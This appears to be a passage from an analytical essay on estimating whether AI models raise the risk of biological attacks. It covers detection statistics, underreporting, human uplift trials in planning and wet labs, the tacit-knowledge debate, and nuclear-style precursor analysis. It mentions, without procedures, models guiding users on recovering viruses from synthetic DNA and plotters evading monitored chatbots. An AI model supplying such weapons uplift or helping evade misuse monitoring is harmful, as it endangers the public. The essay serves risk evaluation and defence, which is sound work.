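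The time needed to show that the rate of attacks has risen depends on the standard of proof. A common standard allows at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rate has not changed, and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). The analyst chooses a period and a threshold, and concludes that the rate has risen if the number of attacks in that period reaches the threshold. In this example, the shortest period that meets both conditions is about 181 years, with a threshold of 15 attacks. Over that time, one would expect about nine attacks at the old rate and 18 at the new one. The chance of reaching 15 is a little over 4% at the old rate and 80% at the new one.

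A common approximation that treats the count as continuous gives about 160 years. An analyst who checked the evidence continually and stopped once it was strong enough either way would still need roughly a century on average.

The number of events matters more than the number of years. Detecting a doubling takes about as long as nine attacks would take at the old rate, which is nine weeks for a type of computer intrusion that happens once a week. Larger changes can be detected much sooner. With the same baseline of one attack in 20 years, a tenfold increase would take about six years to detect, and two attacks in that time would be enough to indicate it.

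Even 181 years is too low, because the calculation treats the old rate as known. A researcher who has seen one attack in 20 years has a 95% confidence interval for the rate that runs from about one attack in 790 years to one in 3.6 years. The top of that range is 220 times the bottom, which is far larger than a doubling. Catalogues of past attacks cannot narrow the range much while their compilers disagree about which cases to include.

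Researchers who study war face a similar wait, even though they have far better data. They have long argued over whether the relative peace since the Second World War reflects a real change or just luck. In the Nautilus interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset says the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before the frequency and severity of wars alone could settle the question.

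### Attacks that never enter the count

So far the example has assumed that every attack enters the record. In practice, the number of AI-assisted attacks that outsiders can expect to count each year is

λ × P(noticed) × P(recognised as deliberate) × P(disclosed) × P(traced to AI)

where λ is the true yearly rate of such attacks and each probability applies to the attacks that passed the previous stage. Someone counting all biological attacks, with or without AI, can drop the last term.

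Nobody noticed some of Aum's releases, and the Oregon outbreak was mistaken for ordinary food poisoning, so the first two probabilities should be below one. Secrecy lowers the third. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that governments and companies keep key evidence about malicious actors and their technical difficulties confidential to prevent misuse, which is one reason AI's real effect on weapons development remains unclear. To trace an attack to AI, investigators must identify the attacker and then recover what he asked and what the model answered. If he ran the model on his own computer, no company would have a record of the exchange.

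Modest losses at each stage add up to a large one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the first three probabilities is 80%. Only 51% of attacks would then enter the public record, and the wait to detect a doubling would grow from 181 years to about 354. The likelihood ratio from three quiet years would fall from 1.16 to 1.08. If investigators could also trace only half of the recorded attacks to AI, about 26% would pass all four stages. AI would still be causing one extra attack every 20 years, but the public would learn of one that had been traced to AI only every 78 years on average.

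A best estimate for each stage, with an honest range around the final result, is more useful here. Taking the worst plausible value at every stage to be safe would be a mistake. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that when analysts combine several limits from the rule of three, the result is more pessimistic than the 5% level they intended.

*Missing data as data* uses burglary to explain why complete reporting matters. If 99% of a city's residents report that they have had no burglaries, burglary there must at least be rare. If 10% report none and the rest say nothing, the evidence that burglary is rare is much weaker. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives two questions that medical reviewers ask about any drug trial with no recorded harm: how thorough were the methods of detection, and how many patients did the researchers study for how long? For biological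 attacks, the second question has a rough answer, but nobody can answer the first with any precision.

Voluntary reports are a poor substitute for systematic monitoring. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that under regulatory guidance, specialists should not use voluntary reports to work out how common a side effect is. Public knowledge of foiled biological plots also comes largely from voluntary reports.

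### What a single attack would leave open

An attack would influence the public far more than any number of quiet years, but neither would show conclusively whether AI had changed the rate of attacks. In the example, exactly one attack in three years is 1.72 times as likely if AI doubled the rate as if AI had no effect. Someone who began 50% confident that AI had doubled the rate should become 63% confident.

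To estimate how likely it is that AI caused a particular attack, an investigator must already know how much AI raised the rate of attacks, which makes the reasoning circular. If AI doubled the rate, half of the attacks that followed would have happened without it. More generally, if AI raised the rate from λ₀ to λ₁, the share of attacks due to AI is (λ₁ − λ₀)/λ₁, which is 90% for a tenfold increase.

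Evidence that an attacker used a chatbot does not show that the chatbot helped, particularly as chatbots become an ordinary way of looking things up. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian account of reporting by the Guardian, describes an alleged plot that Indian police investigated in 2025. A doctor and others were suspected of using chatbots and AI search tools to find information about the toxin ricin. It is unclear whether the answers contributed anything, and a completed attack could easily leave the same doubt.

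Investigators would learn more from evidence of what the attacker could not do beforehand. If an untrained person had failed at the same step for months, asked a model about it and then succeeded, that would be strong evidence that AI made the difference. One such example would refute the claim that models never help, but it would not show how often they help or how many similar people had asked a model and still failed.

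A cautiously high estimate of the baseline rate can also lead analysts to misread a first attack. Winkler and colleagues became interested in counts of zero after Smith's newborn daughter tested positive in a screening programme for rare genetic disorders. Hers was the first positive, following about 13,000 correct negatives, and her parents needed to know whether she had the disorder or the test had produced its first false alarm. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% if the false-alarm rate was set at the rule of three's upper limit, and 5.3% if it was set at the paper's best estimate. Using the upper limit, which looked prudent, made the serious diagnosis seem less likely than it was.

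A cautious estimate of how often biological attacks happened before AI could also lead an analyst to understate AI's part in a new attack. Suppose AI adds 0.05 attacks a year. If the rate before AI was also 0.05, there is a 50% chance that the new attack is one of the extra ones. If the analyst, to avoid understating the danger of biological attacks, instead puts the earlier rate at 0.28, the upper end of the range consistent with one attack in 20 years, the chance falls to 15%.

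All these comparisons also assume that the rate would have stayed the same without AI. Clauset calls a model "stationary" if the rules that generate events do not change over time, but the rules for biological attacks may well be changing. Cheaper laboratory work, a new group with ambitions like Aum's, or better detection of deliberate outbreaks would each raise the recorded count while AI models are improving.

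AI companies also replace their models within months, while an attack could take longer than that to prepare and years to investigate. By the time anyone established what part a model had played, its maker might have retired it. If each new model is much more capable than the last, analysts also cannot use attack-free years under earlier models to estimate the risk from the new one. By the rule of three, six months without an attack would still be consistent with a rate of up to six attacks a year, or 120 times the baseline in the example.

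### Two opposite errors

The absence of an attack in the years since capable models became available is weak evidence that evaluations exaggerate the risk. If AI had doubled the rate in the example, three years without an attack would still have been the most likely outcome. The evidence is weaker still for rarer events. Righetti estimates that AI able to coach people through laboratory work and attack planning might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. That is nearly a sevenfold increase, yet three years without such an epidemic would be only 1.03 times as likely if the chance had stayed the same as if it had risen. He also cites JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, on how little one learns by checking predictions of such rare events against the past.

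The sceptic's argument also overlooks safeguards. Evaluators often want to know how much a model could help an attacker if its protections failed, but the historical record covers models with whatever protections their makers had in place. If those protections worked, a year with few or no incidents is compatible with models having dangerous capabilities.

The absence of attacks is still some evidence, and claiming otherwise is the opposite error. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* avoids it. The article states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own, and adds that this "should not end the inquiry". That is reasonable, but the absence of attacks can settle some questions, or at least narrow them. The table uses the same invented baseline of one attack in 20 years and shows how probable three years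 without an attack would be if the attack rate rose by different amounts.

| Effect of AI on the rate | Attacks a year | Chance of three quiet years, every attack on record | Chance of three quiet years, 51% of attacks on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.05 | 86% | 93% |
| Doubling | 0.1 | 74% | 86% |
| Tenfold | 0.5 | 22% | 46% |
| Twentyfold | 1 | 5% | 22% |
| Fortyfold | 2 | 0.2% | 5% |

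Three years with no recorded attack would be very unlikely if, as some might have predicted, chatbots had soon brought several visible biological attacks a year, even if half of all attacks went unrecorded. Those years are still quite compatible with a tenfold increase in attacks. The absence of recorded attacks is also informative only about attacks that people would notice, such as those that make many people ill and are soon identified as deliberate. If only one attempt in ten became public, the true rate could be up to ten attempts a year, most of them presumably failures.

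More years of observation would tighten these limits slowly, but other kinds of information might tighten them faster. In the Nautilus interview, Clauset suggests that modeling who fought each war, where and why could shorten the wait of 100 to 140 years. Biological attacks are too few for such details to help much, so the extra information has to come from experiments and from events that stop short of an attack.

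## The laboratory bottleneck and the trials that measure it

An AI model could help many people plan a biological attack without the public hearing about it, because they would still have to make the plan work in a laboratory. Someone who fails at that step throws away some cultures and perhaps gives up. Nobody falls ill and the police have nothing to investigate, even though the model gave him real uplift in planning.

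### How a hard step hides help with an easier one

Invented numbers make the effect easier to see. Suppose that 40 people or groups attempt an attack each decade. Of these, 20% get through the planning, 5% of the planners get through the laboratory work, and half of those who remain manage a release that causes harm. The expected number of successful attacks in a decade is

40 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.2

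or one every 50 years. Now suppose that an AI model triples the chance of getting through the planning, from 20% to 60%, and changes nothing else. The expected number of successes triples to 0.6. Under the Poisson model, the chance of at least one success in a decade rises from 18% to 45%.

| Expected outcome of 40 attempts | Without AI | With planning tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at planning | 32 | 16 |
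| Stall in the laboratory | 7.6 | 22.8 |
| Fail at release | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Succeed | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A tripling of the risk would be very serious, yet 55% of decades would still pass without a successful attack. The largest increase would be in the number of people who stall in the laboratory, with about 15 more per decade. By the standard of proof used above for attacks, detecting the change would take a little under four years for someone who could count everyone who reached the laboratory, but about 150 years for someone who could count only successful attacks, because only one in 40 people who reach the laboratory succeeds.

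This calculation uses the same 5% chance of laboratory success for everyone who finishes planning, which is probably wrong. People who can plan such an attack without AI are likely to know some biology, and some will have worked in a laboratory. The 16 extra people who finish planning only because a model helped them may have no laboratory experience. If their chance of success in the laboratory is 1%, they add 0.08 expected successes a decade instead of 0.4. The total is then 0.28, which gives a 24% chance of at least one success. If they have no chance of success in the laboratory, tripling the number of people who finish planning does not raise the risk.

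The average success rate in the laboratory would also mislead an analyst. Adding the extra 16 candidates, who succeed at a rate of 1%, lowers the average from 5% to 2.3%, although nobody has become less skilled. The analyst might conclude that AI was giving people bad laboratory advice, when it had only helped weaker candidates reach the laboratory stage.

A skilled technician, by contrast, might have no idea how to plan an attack, and AI would then supply the one thing he lacked. If all 16 extra people were like him and had a 10% chance in the laboratory, the expected number of successes would be 1.0, and the chance of at least one would be 63%. The same help with planning could leave the risk unchanged or multiply it by five, depending on who receives it. A group also doesn't need both skills in one person, since one member can plan with a model's help while another does the laboratory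 work. Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish lone actors, who remain limited by their own expertise, from organised groups that pool their skills.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The value of help with planning depends on how hard the laboratory work is, and specialists disagree about that. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, argues in her book Barriers to Bioweapons that the need for practical expertise is the greatest obstacle. She disputes that motivation and money are enough for a state or terrorist group to make biological weapons easily and cheaply. In her account, even well-funded weapons programmes have been slow and expensive and have rarely produced what their sponsors expected. Living organisms behave unpredictably because they are sensitive to their surroundings and to handling, and no written procedure can cover every problem. A programme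 also needs the right organisation and management to make use of its experts.

Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* applies a similar argument to individuals and describes delicate procedures that depend on muscle memory and trained senses, which people acquire by working beside someone who already has them. Michael Imperiale, a virologist quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, warns that releasing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. According to the article, a scientist must also know how to work out why one experiment failed and what to change in the next, which nobody can learn from a textbook alone.

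Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also examine past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. From these cases, they identify elements of success in technical projects that a language model can describe in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 and report that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. In their view, models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

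Ouagrham-Gormley's position suggests that the bomb example is weak evidence about biology, because chemical reactions are more predictable than living cells. The example was also chosen because the attempt succeeded, so it cannot show how many people tried something similar and failed. The conversations with models are limited in a different way, because Brent and McKelvey could recognize a wrong answer and press the model on it, which a novice may be unable to do. Nobody in that exercise had to carry out the instructions, either.

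Brent and McKelvey can fairly answer that their opponents' evidence is mostly old. Past weapons programmes failed without a patient adviser available at any hour, so their failures don't show how much one would have helped. People have since put more laboratory practice into words, photographs and videos. Revill and Jefferson take a middle position, arguing that information and communications technology has already partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. They also complain that writers on biological weapons understand the concept poorly and define it inconsistently.

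The disagreement over definitions matters because the two sides sometimes mean different things by "skill". *Tacit knowledge* could mean steady hands, the ability to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, or good judgment about what to try next. A model might improve a person's judgment a lot but their manual skill very little. In the essay *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher asks whether AI lowers the tacit barrier at all or only makes explicit knowledge easier to get.

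Recent tests of AI agents suggest that judgment is still a weakness, though perhaps a fixable one. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave five agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents, running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though they had the relevant knowledge and a one-sentence hint could bring it out. The criteria came from what each laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a reasonable alternative. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks that test how agents read raw and ambiguous laboratory data. Neither benchmark involves a person trying to follow the advice.

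The two sides make different predictions about such a person. If tacit skill is the main barrier, novices with correct instructions should still fail in the laboratory. If explicit knowledge is the main barrier, most failures should come from wrong instructions, and novices should improve as models do. Trials with human participants can test this, but most early trials involved no laboratory work.

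### Trials that stop at the plan

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the earliest of these trials. In a 2023 classroom exercise, students without scientific training used chatbots to gather information about dangerous pathogens, but no comparison group used the internet alone. RAND then ran a trial in which 45 people planned attacks, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well. Experts did not score the AI-assisted plans significantly higher. OpenAI's 2024 trial with 100 participants, half biologists with doctorates and half undergraduates, also found no significant uplift from GPT-4. Peppin and colleagues concluded that access to information was only an early stage of an attack, and they knew of no study connecting help at that stage with success at later ones.

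The models in those trials are now very old, but newer planning trials have the same gap. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large Amazon trial that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Participants in the biological part had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a biology degree. One group planned without a model and revised their plans with one the next day. A second group planned only with the model, and a third only without it. This let the researchers distinguish help in writing a plan from help in improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

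Participants with the model sometimes produced plans that graders rated as highly as an expert's instructions, but the trial confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks. The biological result is mildly reassuring about planning with that model, but it is much weaker evidence about laboratory work, because the graders could only estimate the chance that each step would work. A grader who underestimates what a novice can learn from videos, or overestimates how well a novice follows instructions, will get that estimate wrong, and the trial had no way to detect the error.

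The company Reflection used a weaker version of this design for its Beam model. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, describes a small planning trial that found no significant difference. Nobody tested in a laboratory whether the plans would work, and Reflection says its own wet-lab trials are at an early stage. A small trial can easily miss a real improvement in planning. Even a perfect measurement of planning would not cover the laboratory step, which in the invented chain determines whether tripled planning multiplies the risk by one, three or five.

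### A pilot at Los Alamos

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues tried to measure the missing step directly. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Over about three days, each participant tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, a common procedure in biological research.

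On the first attempt, three of the five participants with AI completed the experiment, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a split at least this favourable to AI would occur about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the paper gives totals of four with AI and three without, but it also says that only one more person in the control group succeeded, which would make that group's total two. In groups of five, one person changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. Researchers also offered help to anyone who got stuck, so neither group's results show what novices could do alone.

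The pilot was more useful for showing what problems participants had with the models. An earlier version of ChatGPT with video and audio repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Participants found its spoken and visual instructions distracting and went back to text. The o1 model seemed to avoid the red-button problem, but some people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

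Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should focus on how AI helps and drop formal tests of statistical significance, because people and conditions vary too much. They also recommended choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, since a task most of the control group can do leaves little room for improvement. Both recommendations look less convincing after the much larger trial that another team had run that summer. Its tasks were so hard that hardly anyone finished them, with or without AI, and the researchers needed large groups and careful statistics to learn anything about the size of the effect.

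### The Active Site trial

Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran that trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the companies' safety filters were off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

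Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no procedures, and had to choose which materials to use. Their tasks represented the main skills involved in producing a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

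The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
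| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The two groups differed by only one person on the main measure, which does not show that AI was useless. The ratio of their success rates has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so mid-2025 models could have more than doubled a novice's chance of finishing or cut it by three quarters. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

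The trial had so little statistical power because the researchers chose the number of participants on the assumption that about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group would finish, and fewer did. A separate panel of specialists and skilled forecasters also expected too much, predicting 12% and 27%. Both groups overestimated how much AI would help and how well novices would do without it. The second error matters beyond this trial because any estimate of the risk from novices has to start with their unaided success rate.

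After seeing how few participants had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and found an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. Because this analysis wasn't chosen in advance, it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it uses much more of the evidence. It suggests that a very large average effect from mid-2025 models is unlikely and a modest one is quite plausible.

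This figure should not be multiplied across tasks. Three gains of 1.4 would compound to nearly 3, but the same statistical model put the gain for the whole core sequence at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One reason may be that the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. In the control group, 18% completed cloning and 12% completed virus production. If the two had been unrelated, about 2% of the group would have done both, yet 6.6% completed the entire sequence. Real attackers are likely to differ in ability in the same way, so a few capable people would pose most of the risk, and an average over all novices would be a poor guide to them.

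Participants with AI also got further before they failed. They completed the cell culture task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them succeeded in getting to the stage in question at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17), with the final stage of cloning the only exception. The trial is a small example of how uplift can go unseen in laboratory work, because this advantage had vanished by the end of the core sequence. If the 144 people who did not finish had been would-be attackers working in private, their progress would have left no publicly observable sign.

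### Hands or bad advice

At first, the trial seemed to support the view that tacit knowledge is the main barrier. The researchers had recorded 60 people in the AI group as requesting materials for the cloning task, and 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 completed the task. If the other 44 knew what to use and still failed, they seemed to lack the hands-on skill.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, challenged this reading in November 2026. The analysis drew on participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many of the 56 participants had requested several sets of materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. The success rate among people who could have succeeded was therefore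 12 of 29, or 41%, about twice the 21% (12 of 56) in the original count.

Many failures that looked like clumsiness thus began with a wrong choice in planning, often one the models had recommended. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Bad advice may also explain why people with AI did worse on this task than people who had to search for themselves, although the difference was only two percentage points.

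The 41% is an upper estimate of how well an average novice would do with good advice. The 29 people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able than the rest, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed in the lab anyway. Cloning also relies more on computation than the other two core tasks, so a better model should help most with cloning, and a corrected answer about materials would not necessarily help someone whose cells keep dying.

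Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they give better answers to badly worded questions. They expect future trials to find greater uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but they measured the quality of the advice, and novices may not ask for it, recognise which parts matter or follow it correctly. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test described earlier, novices using AI scored 28% and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to the Hindustan Times.

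The trial offers mixed evidence on whether practice with AI would close that gap. Although the models could interpret images, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work. But participants who uploaded more images or used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Over the weeks, confidence in the models fell among participants who had access to them and rose among those who didn't.

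Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model. This partly supports the tacit-knowledge side, because watching someone do a procedure seems to have taught things that text did not. It also weakens that side's conclusion, since the videos were free and needed no mentor. More than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn its techniques from an experienced colleague. Revill and Jefferson's middle position fits these results best. Some of what specialists call tacit knowledge can be learned from a screen, but the rest may still stop most novices.

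These results also count against Brent and McKelvey's claim about existing models. They got accurate guidance from 2024 models, yet novices using newer models in 2025 often received wrong answers and rarely finished, most likely because they didn't know what to ask, as specialists do. But if the errors were largely in explicit advice, as the notebooks suggest for cloning, Brent and McKelvey may still be right that the barrier is falling. Neither laboratory trial can show how far it has fallen, because both used models that their makers have since replaced.

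### What a trial can stand in for

Laboratory trials can supply much of the missing evidence about ability. In the invented chain, observers would need about 150 years of attack records to detect a tripling of successes, but a trial can produce hundreds of attempts in one summer and record every failure. Researchers would need roughly 280 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6% to 12%, by a standard approximation with a one-sided test. Such a trial would be nearly four times the size of the Active Site trial, but enough funding would make it possible.

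The trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post by Righetti, another of its senior authors, for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. That is not a large sum for an AI company. By comparison, the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million and another set of biology questions $2.9 million. Most of the trial's costs were fixed, so adding another model for participants to use would be fairly cheap. Finding people who could run such a trial was harder than funding it, and this one took a team of four more than a year.

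Timing is a more serious difficulty. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Righetti proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that companies apply to each model. If a trial showed more uplift than expected, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model it still controlled. That would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because its developer cannot take back the copies.

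Even the evidence on ability covers a narrow group. The Active Site participants were mostly undergraduates working alone, and the rules prevented them from asking anyone for help. A group could divide the work, and an insider might already have the skills and access to a laboratory. Righetti considers trials of expert teams essential but much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

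The trial also gave participants a stocked laboratory and simplified tasks that they never had to combine. About 6% of them completed the core sequence, which happens to be close to the 5% in the invented chain. But Ho and Berg warn that such trials can err in either direction, so a real attacker's chance at the laboratory step could be well below or above that.

Nobody knows how long a real attacker would persist. The trial paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for staying to the end, and 25 of the 153 still left early or missed too many sessions to count as full participants. People paid to practise harmless techniques may give up sooner than a fanatic, or they may last longer than someone working in secret, spending his savings and watching one culture after another fail. AI could also affect persistence, by encouraging a discouraged user or by giving him so many wrong answers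 that he stops. A longer trial could provide useful data on how paid volunteers respond to failure, but it would not show how attackers respond.

Trials also leave out the attacker's choice of method. Active Site told participants what to produce, and Amazon gave its participants an agent, a target and a fictional attacker's biography. Real plotters choose for themselves and may choose badly, as Aum Shinrikyo did when it released a vaccine strain of anthrax. They may also decide that a gun or a bomb would serve them better. A model could improve a poor choice or dissuade someone from using a biological weapon, and a trial that fixes the choice in advance would not measure either effect.

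No trial, however large, can measure motive or the number of attempts. The chain began with 40 attempts a decade, and laboratory results can't show whether the true figure is 4 or 400.

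## What makes a partial signal count as evidence

Evidence about the number of attempts has to come from observable events short of an attack, such as an arrest, a suspicious order or a worrying conversation with a chatbot. Nuclear engineers also rely on partial signals because meltdowns are rare, as do medical researchers because patients may live for decades after a trial begins.

A precursor event is an observable event that goes only part of the way to a catastrophe. For example, a reactor might lose its outside power while a backup generator is broken, but not melt down. A surrogate measure is a quantity that people observe in place of an outcome that is too rare or comes too late. Researchers may track cholesterol, for instance, instead of waiting for heart attacks. A surrogate doesn't have to be on the path to the harm, as long as the two rise and fall together.

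Acquiring a pathogen is a precursor event, because a plotter could not attack without one. A model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test is at best a surrogate, because nobody gets closer to an attack when a model answers a test question. Each foiled plot is a precursor, and the yearly total of foiled plots becomes a surrogate if someone uses it to judge whether the risk is growing.

### How nuclear regulators use precursors

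The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the best-developed system for learning from precursors. Its method goes back to a 1975 government study of reactor safety. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this study was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in a complex machine. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a loss of power, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Engineers give each branch a probability and multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in a damaged core.

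In 1978 a review committee recommended that the NRC apply this analysis to things that had gone wrong at power plants. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme the following summer, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure. Federal regulations require plant operators to report certain events, and a contractor screens out about 85% of the reports. For the rest, an analyst may take a computer model of the plant in question, enter the failures that occurred, and calculate

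P(core damage | what happened)

which is the chance that the core would have been damaged, given those failures. If a part was broken but nothing had yet called on it, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million. At one in ten thousand it is an "important" precursor, and at one in a thousand a "significant" one, which the NRC reports to Congress.

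In February 1996, for example, a transformer at the Catawba plant shorted out during a storm and cut off outside power. One backup generator did not connect for almost two and a half hours. The core was unharmed, but NRC analysts estimated that the chance of damage had been two in a thousand.

Few events get that close. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* counts 63,005 events and conditions that the NRC evaluated between 1969 and 2005. Only 262 exceeded one in a million, 26 exceeded one in a thousand and three exceeded one in ten. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for 2024, nine from the 165 reports that operators filed and one from an inspection.

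The NRC can use these probabilities to track the risk of a meltdown even in years without one. A hundred separate events, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to an accident, add up to roughly a tenth of an expected accident. The probabilities also show how much each precursor adds to the risk, which a simple count does not. The NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, but two accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

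### Three conditions that biological misuse does not meet

The programme works because engineers know the event tree, operators have to report, and nobody is trying to defeat the system.

Engineers designed the reactors, so they can list most of the ways they can fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is not true of the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and operate in open-ended settings. For biological weapons, the attack chain is a rough event tree. In the invented example of 40 attempts a decade, the chance of causing harm was 0.5% for someone who had just begun, 2.5% for someone who had finished planning, and 50% for someone who had finished the laboratory work. With real figures, an analyst could score a foiled plot much as the NRC scores a broken generator. But only the laboratory step has anything like a measured value, and that came from paid volunteers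 doing harmless tasks. Estimates of the chance that someone who has only asked a chatbot about a pathogen will go on to cause harm could differ by several powers of ten.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) tries to apply the nuclear method to AI despite the lack of data. Jackson and colleagues describe an approach in which assessors trace paths from what a system can do to the harm it could cause, then place each risk in a band and write down their assumptions. This is a sensible way to organise expert judgment and makes disagreements easier to locate, but it does not supply the missing failure rates.

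Compulsory reporting has gaps even in the nuclear industry. Operators usually don't file a report when a single part fails in a system with several backups, and no operator had reported the precursor that inspectors found in 2024. The gaps are far larger for biological misuse, because the public learns of foiled plots and company cases largely through voluntary reports.

The lack of an adversary may matter most. A pump does not adapt to inspections, so last year's failure rate is a fair guide to this year's. The NRC excludes security-related event reports from the programme, so its long record offers little guidance on deliberate attacks. An attacker looks for the weakest barrier, and if he reads how police caught someone else, he can avoid the same mistake. The barriers' average failure rates would therefore tend to understate his chances of success.

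### The Prentice condition

A surrogate needs no event tree, but it does need a dependable relationship with the outcome. Medical researchers once accepted a strong correlation as enough. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter rule, that a surrogate must capture the whole of a treatment's effect on the outcome. Let Z be the treatment a person received, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, with T = 1 if it occurs. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the condition is

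P(T = 1 | S, Z) = P(T = 1 | S)

Treated and untreated people with the same value of the surrogate must face the same risk. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, so P(T = 1 | S) has to differ from P(T = 1).

Prentice's main example is breast cancer screening, where researchers might want to judge a programme by the number of advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. The condition allows screening to change how many women develop advanced cancer, but not the death rate among women who have it or among women who don't. Prentice also stresses that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure might work for comparing two blood-pressure drugs but is unlikely to work for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

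For biological misuse, the "treatment" is access to an AI model, the outcome is a successful attack, and a finished plan could be the surrogate. The invented chain shows how the condition can fail. Without AI, 2.5% of finished plans led to harm. With AI, the figure fell to about 1.2%, because the extra people it helped to finish planning were weak in the laboratory. The number of finished plans tripled, but the expected number of successful attacks rose by only 40%. If the model also helped in the laboratory, each plan would become more dangerous, and counting plans could understate the increase in attacks.

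*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) warns that a treatment may improve a surrogate while harming the patient. Similarly, stricter monitoring of chatbots could reduce the number of alerts without reducing the risk if it drove serious plotters to models that nobody monitors.

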